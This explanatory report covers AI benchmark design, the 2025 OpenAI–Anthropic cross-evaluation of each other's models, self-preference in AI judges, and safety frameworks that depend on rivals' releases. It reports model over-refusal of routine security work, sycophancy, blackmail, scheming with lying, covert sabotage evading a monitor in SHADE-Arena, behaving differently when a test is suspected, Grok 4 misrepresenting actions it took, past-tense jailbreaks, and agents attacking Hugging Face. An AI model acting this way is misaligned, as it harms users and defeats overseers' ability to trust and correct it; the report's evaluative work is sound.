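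Pay can also affect how quickly experts work, since a fixed fee or a bonus for speed gives them more reason to hurry than an hourly rate does. Patwardhan and colleagues describe their experts as "well compensated", which doesn't specify how they were paid. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies relying on benchmarks to show regulatory compliance should disclose the credentials and pay structure of the experts who wrote the hardest questions, and whether models have already come close to the maximum score.

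### Is a human standard more stable than a rival's score?

One clear advantage of a human standard is that a model's score doesn't fall when better models come out. Claude Opus 4.1 led GDPval in 2025, winning or tying against professionals 47.6% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken it, but its result against the same professionals hasn't changed. A company that found this good enough in 2025 has no reason to change its mind just because GPT-5.5 came out.

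The human standard stays fixed only if the tasks, graders and people stay the same. GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than half when METR changed its tasks, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the GDPval scores of December 2025 and April 2026 come from the same kind of grader. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software checks it. Anyone claiming that a model has reached human level therefore needs to specify the people, the tasks and the scoring method.

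Human standards also become less informative once models pass them. Suppose one model is rated 50 points above another on Arena's scale and there are no ties. If the weaker model beats professionals 50% of the time, the stronger one should beat them 57% of the time. If the weaker model already wins 90% of the time, the stronger one should win only 92.3%. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but the difference in win rates shrinks from 7 percentage points to 2.3, which is small enough for disagreement between graders to hide.

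METR can make its scale precise again by adding longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Three people attempting a task that takes a working month would need about 500 hours in total, and some of them might fail. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models, so that the test has no upper limit. The test would then distinguish between the best models again, but it would compare them with rival models and, like GDPval-AA, no longer show how they compare with a professional.

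## Rivals test each other's safety: the OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of 2025

GDPval and METR's time horizons measure what models can do. Safety testers also want to know how models behave when a user or a situation pushes them towards causing harm. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests of this kind on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August.

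Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 wasn't available yet. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

All six models were already on the market. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that the testers used the public developer interface, but that each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models that would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves rather than ChatGPT or the Claude app, which add instructions and filters that might block some of the same behaviour.

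The companies chose different tests. Anthropic tested for willingness to help with misuse, *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to evade oversight. OpenAI (2025) tested whether models put a developer's instructions before a user's, resisted *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and avoided false statements of fact. It also tested for *scheming*, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor and then lying about it.

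### What Anthropic found

Anthropic automated most of its main test. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals acted as the *auditor*. It started each conversation from one of 250 short scenario descriptions, played the user, and invented the documents and tool responses that the tested model saw. Claude Opus 4 then acted as the judge and scored each conversation. It wasn't told which model had taken part, though in rare cases a model named itself. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

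On most measures, o3 was at least as well aligned as the Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but often helped less fully and needed a more elaborate pretext. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. In the most worrying conversations, a simulated user described apparently delusional beliefs. The model at first disagreed and suggested getting help, then started encouraging the user a few turns later. This was most common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, though Bowman and colleagues saw examples in every model, including o3.

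o3's caution had a cost. It inappropriately refused requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In one scenario, it kept refusing routine work for a company's security team.

Bowman and colleagues also ran a second automated auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, 50 times on each model. It made many short attempts to get harmful answers instead of holding one long conversation. OpenAI's models were again somewhat easier to misuse, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude models. Its advantage in the main test may therefore depend on the style of attack.

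### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's results were more evenly split:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% |
| Following the developer when the user disagrees | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini ahead, partly because of grading errors |
| Answering factual questions without web search | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more false statements |
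| Scheming, in 13 scenarios run 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 lowest; almost no difference between the companies |

The factual tests showed a trade-off between refusing to answer and answering wrongly. When OpenAI asked about real people, the Claude models refused almost ten times as often as o3. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so Claude's refusals reduced the number of errors without making the answers it did give more reliable than o3's.

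Refusals also varied by subject. Both Claude models refused about 33% of history questions. On music, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of questions and Opus 4 refused 62%. Of the music questions they answered, Sonnet 4 got 25% right and Opus 4 got 50% right.

Whether it is better to answer or refuse depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −k. If a model answers a share a of the questions and gets a share c of those right, its average score is

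a × (c − k × (1 − c))

Two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, are each right half the time when they answer. Out of 100 questions, Alder answers 90 and gets 45 right, while Birch answers 30 and gets 15 right. If a correct answer earns one point and an error deducts half a point, Alder scores 22.5 and Birch 7.5. If an error deducts 2 points, Alder scores −45 and Birch −15. Alder would be the better choice for a pub quiz and Birch for a medical reference.

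The test conditions were also artificial. OpenAI turned off web search because it makes the test almost trivial. OpenAI suggests that its own models may do worse without search because it trains them to work with search.

The two reports describe different kinds of refusal, which is why they seem to disagree about which company's models refuse too much. OpenAI found that Claude refused far more than o3, mostly when Claude was unsure of a fact. Anthropic found that o3 refused more than Claude, mostly when harmless work resembled something dangerous. Either report alone would have misled a customer about which model was more helpful.

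### Why the scores don't form a ranking

Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic ran its main test in a text-only harness it had built for Claude. Models had to call tools by writing commands between special tags in the conversation, instead of using the mechanism in OpenAI's interface. GPT-4o and o3 clearly got this wrong in about 6% of their conversations, and slightly more often in conversations where they tried to use a tool. Most often, the model wrote that it was using a tool but ended its turn without doing so.

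The harness also discarded a model's hidden reasoning between turns, as ARC Prize's Standard harness did with GPT-6 Astra. Bowman and colleagues don't think these problems changed the results on misuse or sycophancy much. The problems were more serious in the complicated scenarios about deception and self-preservation, where the auditor and the judge also struggled. Anthropic published no scores for those scenarios.

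Anthropic also ran its own models without extended thinking, while o3 and o4-mini reason on every turn, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage. The effect is hard to judge because reasoning sometimes made Claude worse in OpenAI's tests. For example, Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off.

A poor harness can make a model look safer than it is. In SHADE-Arena, another of Anthropic's tests, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing the side task. Claude models succeeded at the harmful tasks much more often than OpenAI's models did. But they also did better on the ordinary tasks, so Bowman and colleagues compared the models by the ratio of the two success rates.

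Suppose one model, Alder, completes 60% of the ordinary tasks and 12% of the harmful ones, and another, Birch, completes 30% and 6%. Alder succeeds at sabotage twice as often, but each model's success rate on harmful tasks is a fifth of its rate on ordinary ones, so Alder may just be more competent in this harness. On Anthropic's test, differences in competence explained most of the gap between the companies, though o3 was still worse at covert sabotage than expected and o4-mini was better. If OpenAI's models did badly because of the harness, they could be more dangerous in a better one.

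The choice of scenarios created a different imbalance. Anthropic had designed one set around Claude's known faults, including scenarios in which a model might resort to blackmail. It had to modify these scenarios for o3 and o4-mini, so their blackmail rates of 9% and 1% aren't comparable with other models'. Models that didn't do what a scenario was testing for often misbehaved in some other way, so a low blackmail rate doesn't mean that a model behaved well.

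OpenAI's tests had the opposite slant. The company had developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, and SimpleQA selected questions that were difficult for ChatGPT. In the test of conflicting instructions, human testers had found prompts that worked on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed those same prompts to Claude. An attacker who adapted to Claude's replies might have done better, so Claude's small lead over o3 isn't convincing.

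Suppose, for example, that Alder and Birch each misbehave in 20 of 100 scenarios, and that their failures are unrelated. If a researcher studying Alder keeps only the 20 scenarios in which it misbehaved, Alder fails all 20 and Birch fails about 4, although the two models are equally safe. The distortion shrinks as the models' failures overlap more.

Anthropic said it didn't make precise numerical comparisons because it had more access to its own models, and more experience with them, than it had with OpenAI's. Its tools also didn't support o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, and it couldn't use tests that require reading a model's private reasoning.

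The absolute scores meant little because they depended on a fairly arbitrary mix of scenarios. If 20 of the 250 scenarios invite misuse, a model that helps in half of those helps in 4% of all scenarios. If 40 invite misuse, the same model's figure is 8%. Changing the mix would affect every model's score, though, so a clear difference between two models can still be informative.

### Do judge models favour their own kind?

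Anthropic used a Claude model to score Claude models against a competitor's. If the judge favoured Claude models, o3's good result would be more credible, since o3 did well despite the bias, but the poor results of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would be less credible. However, those two models also did clearly worse than the reasoning models in OpenAI's own jailbreak test, so bias in Anthropic's judge is unlikely to be the sole cause of their poor results.

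Researchers have measured this bias in several ways. In *COMPOSITION, NOT CONVERSATION*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had eleven open-weight models answer questions about images, then had each model grade all eleven models' answers, producing about 1.74 million judgements. Because every judge graded the same answers, the researchers could separate favouritism from a model's ability and from a judge's general leniency.

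For example, suppose Alder marks 70% of its own answers correct, while the other judges mark 60% of them correct. Alder may just be lenient. If it also marks other models' answers correct more often than the other judges do, by 7 percentage points, leniency explains 7 of the 10 points, and the other 3 are self-preference.

Teja and colleagues found that all eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. The researchers also compared the models' grades with human grades for 400 conversations. A majority vote of the eleven models agreed with the humans 96.0% of the time, versus 92.5% for the best single model.

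It isn't clear how well these figures apply to Anthropic's test. The judges were small models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a more capable judge might be less biased. But they only had to compare an answer with a reference answer, and deciding whether a long conversation is sycophantic leaves more room for a judge's preferences.

*OPOR-Bench* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI judges with human experts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored crisis reports written by five models, including themselves, on 15 criteria, and three experts scored some of the same reports. On 11 criteria covering facts and public opinion, GPT-4o's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.72 to 0.85, while DeepSeek-V3's correlated at only 0.07 to 0.64. Both judges did worse on the reports' recommendations, where the experts also agreed less with each other.

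High agreement with experts doesn't rule out self-preference. A judge that added half a point to every report of its own could still put most reports in nearly the right order. With human scores, a tester can check for this directly:

self-preference = (judge − human, on its own reports) − (judge − human, on other models' reports)

If GPT-4o scored its own reports 0.6 points higher than the experts did, and other models' reports 0.4 points higher, its self-preference would be 0.2 points. The correlations Yu and colleagues report are evidence that GPT-4o is the better of the two judges, but they can't show that it is impartial.

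The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an open-source version of the automated auditor and compared five models as judges of safety conversations: two Claude models, two OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed more closely with them on other developers' models. Anthropic called this slight evidence of bias. It did not report a similar pattern for the Claude judges, though it had an interest in the result and had optimised the judging instructions for Claude Opus 4.1.

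The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did, so a second judge from the same developer is a weak check on the first. Judges are also inconsistent. When the same model scored the same conversations twice, the correlation between its scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85.

Averaging scores from several developers' judges reduces favouritism but doesn't treat all companies equally. Suppose judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each add 3 points to their own company's models. Each of these companies then keeps a 1-point bonus in the average, while a company with no judge on the panel, such as xAI, gets no bonus.

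An automated grader can also be unfair without favouring models from its own family. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a landlord asks how to hide discrimination against tenants. OpenAI's grader marked Sonnet 4's outright refusal as safe, but marked Opus 4's response, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants, as a failure. OpenAI found such errors for every model, but more often for the two Claude models, and concluded that these errors accounted for most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models.

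OpenAI's scoring magnified these errors. The test had 60 harmful questions with about 20 variations each, or roughly 1,200 attempts, and the main score covered only the tenth of answers graded most harmful. If a model resisted every attempt but the grader wrongly marked 60 of its answers as completely harmful, those 60 would make up half of the 120 that counted, and the model would score 50% even though the grader was wrong only 5% of the time.

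### What each company learned

Neither company said the other's tests had revealed a serious danger it didn't already know about. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings on misuse and sycophancy generally matched problems it was already working on, and that it had seen similar strengths in its reasoning models. It valued Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as whistleblowing and very long conversations that drift into spiritual language, because they went beyond the areas it prioritised in its own tests. Testing Claude also showed OpenAI that its automated grader handled some polite refusals badly.

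Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, but it didn't name a fault that its own tests had missed. One possible example is vulnerability to the "past tense" jailbreak, in which a user asks how people did something harmful in the past. Both Claude models were most vulnerable to this attack, while o3 was noticeably more resistant. Another possible example is Claude's tendency to refuse factual questions, which OpenAI said deserved specific attention. Anthropic also learned that its test harness was poorly suited to other companies' models.

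The exercise may still have revealed blind spots that neither company described. Both had already published some results of their own safety tests, for example in system cards, but neither report lists which of the other company's findings were new.

Both companies had newer models by the time they published their findings. Anthropic said Opus 4.1 showed significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy, and OpenAI reported substantial improvements in GPT-5. These claims came from each company's evaluation of its own model, and the exchange had not covered either model.

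### Open tools instead of a second exchange

Leaders at both companies said they wanted more joint safety testing, according to AI News, but no second exchange between them appears to have been published. Bowman and colleagues had expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise with unfamiliar models. Commercial rivalry may also have been an obstacle. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month, after OpenAI allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

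Bowman and colleagues thought it was easier to publish the tests so that anyone could run them. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri with 111 scenarios that roughly reproduce Anthropic's results from the exchange. Anthropic ran them on 14 models, with five models each serving as both auditor and judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 scores per tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best overall results.

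The harness problem remains even with an open tool. Two of the open-weight models, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, often got the tool-use format wrong when Anthropic ran them through an outside service. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it acted as if it were the model under test in about 10% of conversations.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of scenarios to 181 and used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it. The panel had no xAI judge, but Anthropic also read the conversations and found the same pattern, so judge bias probably doesn't explain the result.

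Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better because of it. Recent Claude models said they suspected a test much more often than Gemini 3 Pro did, so a comparison may make Claude look better than it is. Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter for unrealistic ones, which together reduced such remarks by a median of 47.3% for Claude models. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The changes also made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and some models missed them as a result.

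Anthropic later handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see its results as neutral. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Petri's third version has an add-on that can run a model with its real instructions and harness. This should make tests more realistic, but they would then compare each company's software as well as its model.

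Anthropic now includes rival models in some of its own safety assessments. In 2026, it used Petri to compare an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI, Google, Moonshot AI and xAI, and found that version consistently at or near the front on safety measures. The alignment summary for Claude Sonnet 5, however, compares the model only with other Claude models. It did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but worse than recent Opus and Mythos models. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra included a rival in only one of its six alignment rows.

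Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere have continued to test models from across the industry. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran simulated workplace scenarios on models from six developers and used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. They warn against ranking the models by these results, partly because they had adjusted the scenarios to draw out bad behaviour from particular models. They also ran each scenario only 20 times per model, so a model that misbehaved in 10 runs could have a true rate of about 30% to 70%, and one that never misbehaved could have a true rate of up to 16%.

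## Safety rules that depend on what rivals release

The leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that set out how they decide whether to release a model, and some of the rules in them depend on what rivals have released. Under such a rule, a model that was too dangerous to release in January might become acceptable in June because a competitor had released something similar.

A rival's conduct can enter such a rule in three ways:

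- A developer may relax its own safeguards after a rival releases a comparable system with weaker ones.
- It may promise to hold back a dangerous model only while it is ahead of its rivals.
- It may count only *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what systems already available make possible.

### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities that could cause severe harm, such as those useful for biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI requires stronger safeguards as a model reaches higher levels. When OpenAI announced the current version in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, it would

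1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed,
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment,
3. assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's).

The rival must have already released the system, and a forecast that it will isn't enough. But the announcement names no outside body to check OpenAI's assessment. The third condition is also a marginal-risk test, because it concerns how much the change adds to a risk that the rival has already raised.

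The fourth condition limits how far safeguards can fall, but the limit depends on the least careful developer. Suppose two companies have safeguards rated 90 out of 100, and both have a clause like OpenAI's. A third company, which has made no promises, releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 40. If the first two judge that overall risk would hardly change, each may lower its safeguards to 41. They can't use the clause to push each other any lower, but the third company's release has more than halved the protection they must provide.

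The clause drew criticism when it came out, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks (Fortune, 2025).

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. It required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as PC Gamer reported when Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced an appendix of commitments related to competitors instead. The July text, version 3.4, describes three situations:

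| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors who have, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until then |
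| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It can do so in either of two ways. It could be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the rate of AI progress could double in a way that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic gives the example of a field whose effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold, which is two years' growth in one.

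This threshold is high and covers only one kind of danger. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate AI research wouldn't trigger either commitment to delay.

The table also has a gap when a rival is level with Anthropic and has poor safeguards. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors aren't all safe, so neither delay applies. This case is fairly likely because the second delay requires all competitors to be safe. If four competitors each had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, independently of each other, the chance that all four did would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each one, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

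Establishing who is in the lead may be just as hard. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and GPT-6.2 Astra led in another. A company that wanted to keep going could probably find a test on which a rival was close behind.

These are minimum commitments. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The July text adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover.

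In the policy, Anthropic also separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which would probably mean security near the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. On its own, Anthropic promises to cover more kinds of use with protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

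### When Anthropic may argue from marginal risk

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. A report may argue that its models' risks are lower when compared with those that other AI systems unavoidably pose. But if Anthropic finds that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on this argument to proceed, it must also explain

- how its models' abilities and safeguards compare with competitors',
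- how that comparison affected its assessment,
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. Normally the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve it too.

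These requirements make the argument visible and give more people a chance to reject it, but they don't set a limit on total risk above which Anthropic would have to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't list conditions that DeepMind must meet before adopting weaker safeguards.

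Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, reserved its most serious risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A Meta model could stay below that level if a rival's model already made the same scenario possible, so Meta didn't need a separate clause for relaxing its rules after a rival's release.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk already present. The first release raises the risk from 100 to 105. The second may add 5% of 105, which brings it to 110.25. After n releases that each use the full allowance g, the risk is

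R_n = R_0 × (1 + g)^n

With g = 0.05 and n = 10, this is 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63, an increase of about 63%.

| Allowed increase per release | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +10% | +22% |
| 5% | +63% | +165% |
| 10% | +159% | +573% |

If three companies each released a flagship model every four months, ten releases would take little more than a year. If each release raised the risk 5% above the previous level, the fifteenth would bring it to more than double its starting level, even though every company had followed the rule.

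This is the most the rule allows, not a forecast, because some releases will add no risk and defenders also improve. A bank that uses new models to fix its software may be safer after ten releases than it was before them.

But tests would have trouble detecting the individual steps. Suppose a model completes 40% of the tasks in a 100-task test of dangerous abilities, and its successor's success rate is 5% higher in relative terms, or 42%. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 14 points, so a developer could truthfully report no significant increase. Ten such steps would bring the rate to 65%. That 25-point increase would be well outside the margin, but people would see it only if they still compared new models with the first one.

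A fixed baseline prevents this drift. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which concerns whether a model can replace expertise that a team would otherwise need to recruit. A footnote gives an example of this "otherwise" baseline, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Models released since then don't raise it, so a rival's new model can't make Anthropic's look less dangerous.

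### What the EU accepts as a reference model

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also allows comparisons between models, but it restricts which models a developer can compare against. Developers who sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a signatory can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. For example, the signatory doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators.

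A reference model has to meet three conditions. It must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment and been found to have acceptable risks. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

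To show that a new model is similarly safe or safer, the developer needs evidence of three kinds:

- It can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, for instance in their safeguards, is likely to increase the risk.

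The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for what it doesn't know about the reference model.

A rival's reckless release shouldn't lower the standard, because a model with unacceptable risks can't serve as a reference. The Code also requires developers to know enough about the reference model, which makes it hard to use a closed rival. It presumes they know enough about their own models, and about others if they have all the necessary information, including the trained parameters. OpenAI doesn't have Claude's parameters, and Anthropic doesn't have GPT-6 Astra's. Most reference models will therefore probably be the developer's own earlier models, which had to meet a standard themselves.

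Some drift is still possible because the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase risk, and these could add up. How far they add up depends largely on whether a model that took the lighter route can later serve as a reference. If only fully assessed models qualify, a developer has to keep comparing new models with the same reference.

OpenAI covers its duties under the EU AI Act in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach. If it relaxed the Preparedness Framework because of a rival, those duties would stay the same.

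### The case for marginal risk

If anyone can already download a model that gives working instructions for an attack, a second company protects nobody by withholding an equally able model. It loses customers, and an attacker uses the first model. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made a related argument about open-weight models in 2024. They wanted researchers to compare a model's risks with those of existing technology, such as web search, because showing that a model can provide dangerous information doesn't show that it makes an attack easier.

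Anthropic's argument also concerns who remains at the frontier. Anthropic says in its policy that if a careful developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

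In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It called training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and said a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A rule that depends on rivals weakens this incentive but creates another, to judge that rivals are close behind or that their safeguards are poor.

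### The case against it

The argument from availability holds only if an equally capable system is available, and often none is. The best open-weight and Chinese models trail the frontier by several months, and Kimi K3 did worse than the strongest American models in the US and UK governments' cyber tests. A frontier developer that cited K3 would be comparing its model with a weaker one. A closed rival may be equally capable, but its safeguards may stop most attackers from using it for the same purpose.

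Harms can also add up when several guarded systems are available. Suppose each model blocks 90% of attempts to misuse it, and an attacker tries one model after another. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of getting past at least one of n models is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each model's safeguards, the chance of getting past at least one of five models is 41%. Each new model is no worse than the others, but it gives the attacker another chance. The increase is smaller if the same trick works on all of them, and it disappears if an equally capable model with no safeguards is already available.

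The most serious difficulty is that each developer can cite the other. Suppose a dangerous model adds 10 units of risk if it is the first of its kind and 1 unit if it is the second. Two companies each have one ready, and each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will release first. Each then expects its own release to add

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 units

If both companies accept anything below 3 units, both will release and together add 11 units, whereas they would add none if both held back. OpenAI's condition that the rival must already have released its system blocks this reasoning, because the first company to release can't use a rival's release as justification. Anthropic's commitment to delay while in the lead is more vulnerable to this reasoning, because it depends on whether a competitor will "soon" have a similar model.

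Zvi Mowshowitz objects mainly to Anthropic's change of policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he sums up the new position as permission to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did it first, because "they started it". He credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes future coordination between labs and governments harder. This objection matters even if one accepts Anthropic's reasoning, because the agreement Anthropic wants would require companies to trust each other's commitments.

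Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, says the specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Anthropic accepts in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have done so. A regulator that applied one standard to everyone would remove the competitive reason for each exception.

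### Revisions after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities had made its work on safeguards more urgent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. With that much overhead, a developer might want an exception if its rivals don't do the same monitoring.

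On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement, which contains the clause on rivals. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which none of its earlier models had reached, and said this required stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a few days before the attack. In October, the company published a roadmap that includes plans for a further policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The roadmap suggests that a rule on how fast research proceeds may be needed in addition to rules against deploying dangerous models.

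On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, a condition that concerns its own safeguards rather than anyone else's.

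In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A six-week delay is compatible with that view. It is also a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that Anthropic's old policy could have required, so it doesn't show that the company would accept such a pause if its rivals kept going.

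OpenAI would have to disclose any use of its clause publicly, and Anthropic would have to explain in a Risk Report any reliance on marginal risk. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". In the best-known decisions since then, both companies tightened their precautions. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed its next model.

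Anthropic's newest rule may again depend on what rivals release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models. If "the frontier" means the best model from any company, a model that only catches up with a rival's wouldn't trigger the wait. If it means Anthropic's own best model, almost every new flagship would trigger it.

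## Do comparisons with rivals predict success and harm?

Companies that mention rivals in their safety rules fear losing customers and influence if they hold back and their rivals don't. That fear makes sense if a company's success depends on how its models compare with its rivals', but the harm a model can do may not depend on that comparison.

### A simple model of market share

Economists often describe how customers choose with a *logit* model. Each company's product has a quality q, and a number a measures how strongly customers respond to quality. Company i's share of the market is

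share_i = exp(a × q_i) / (sum of exp(a × q_j) over all companies j)

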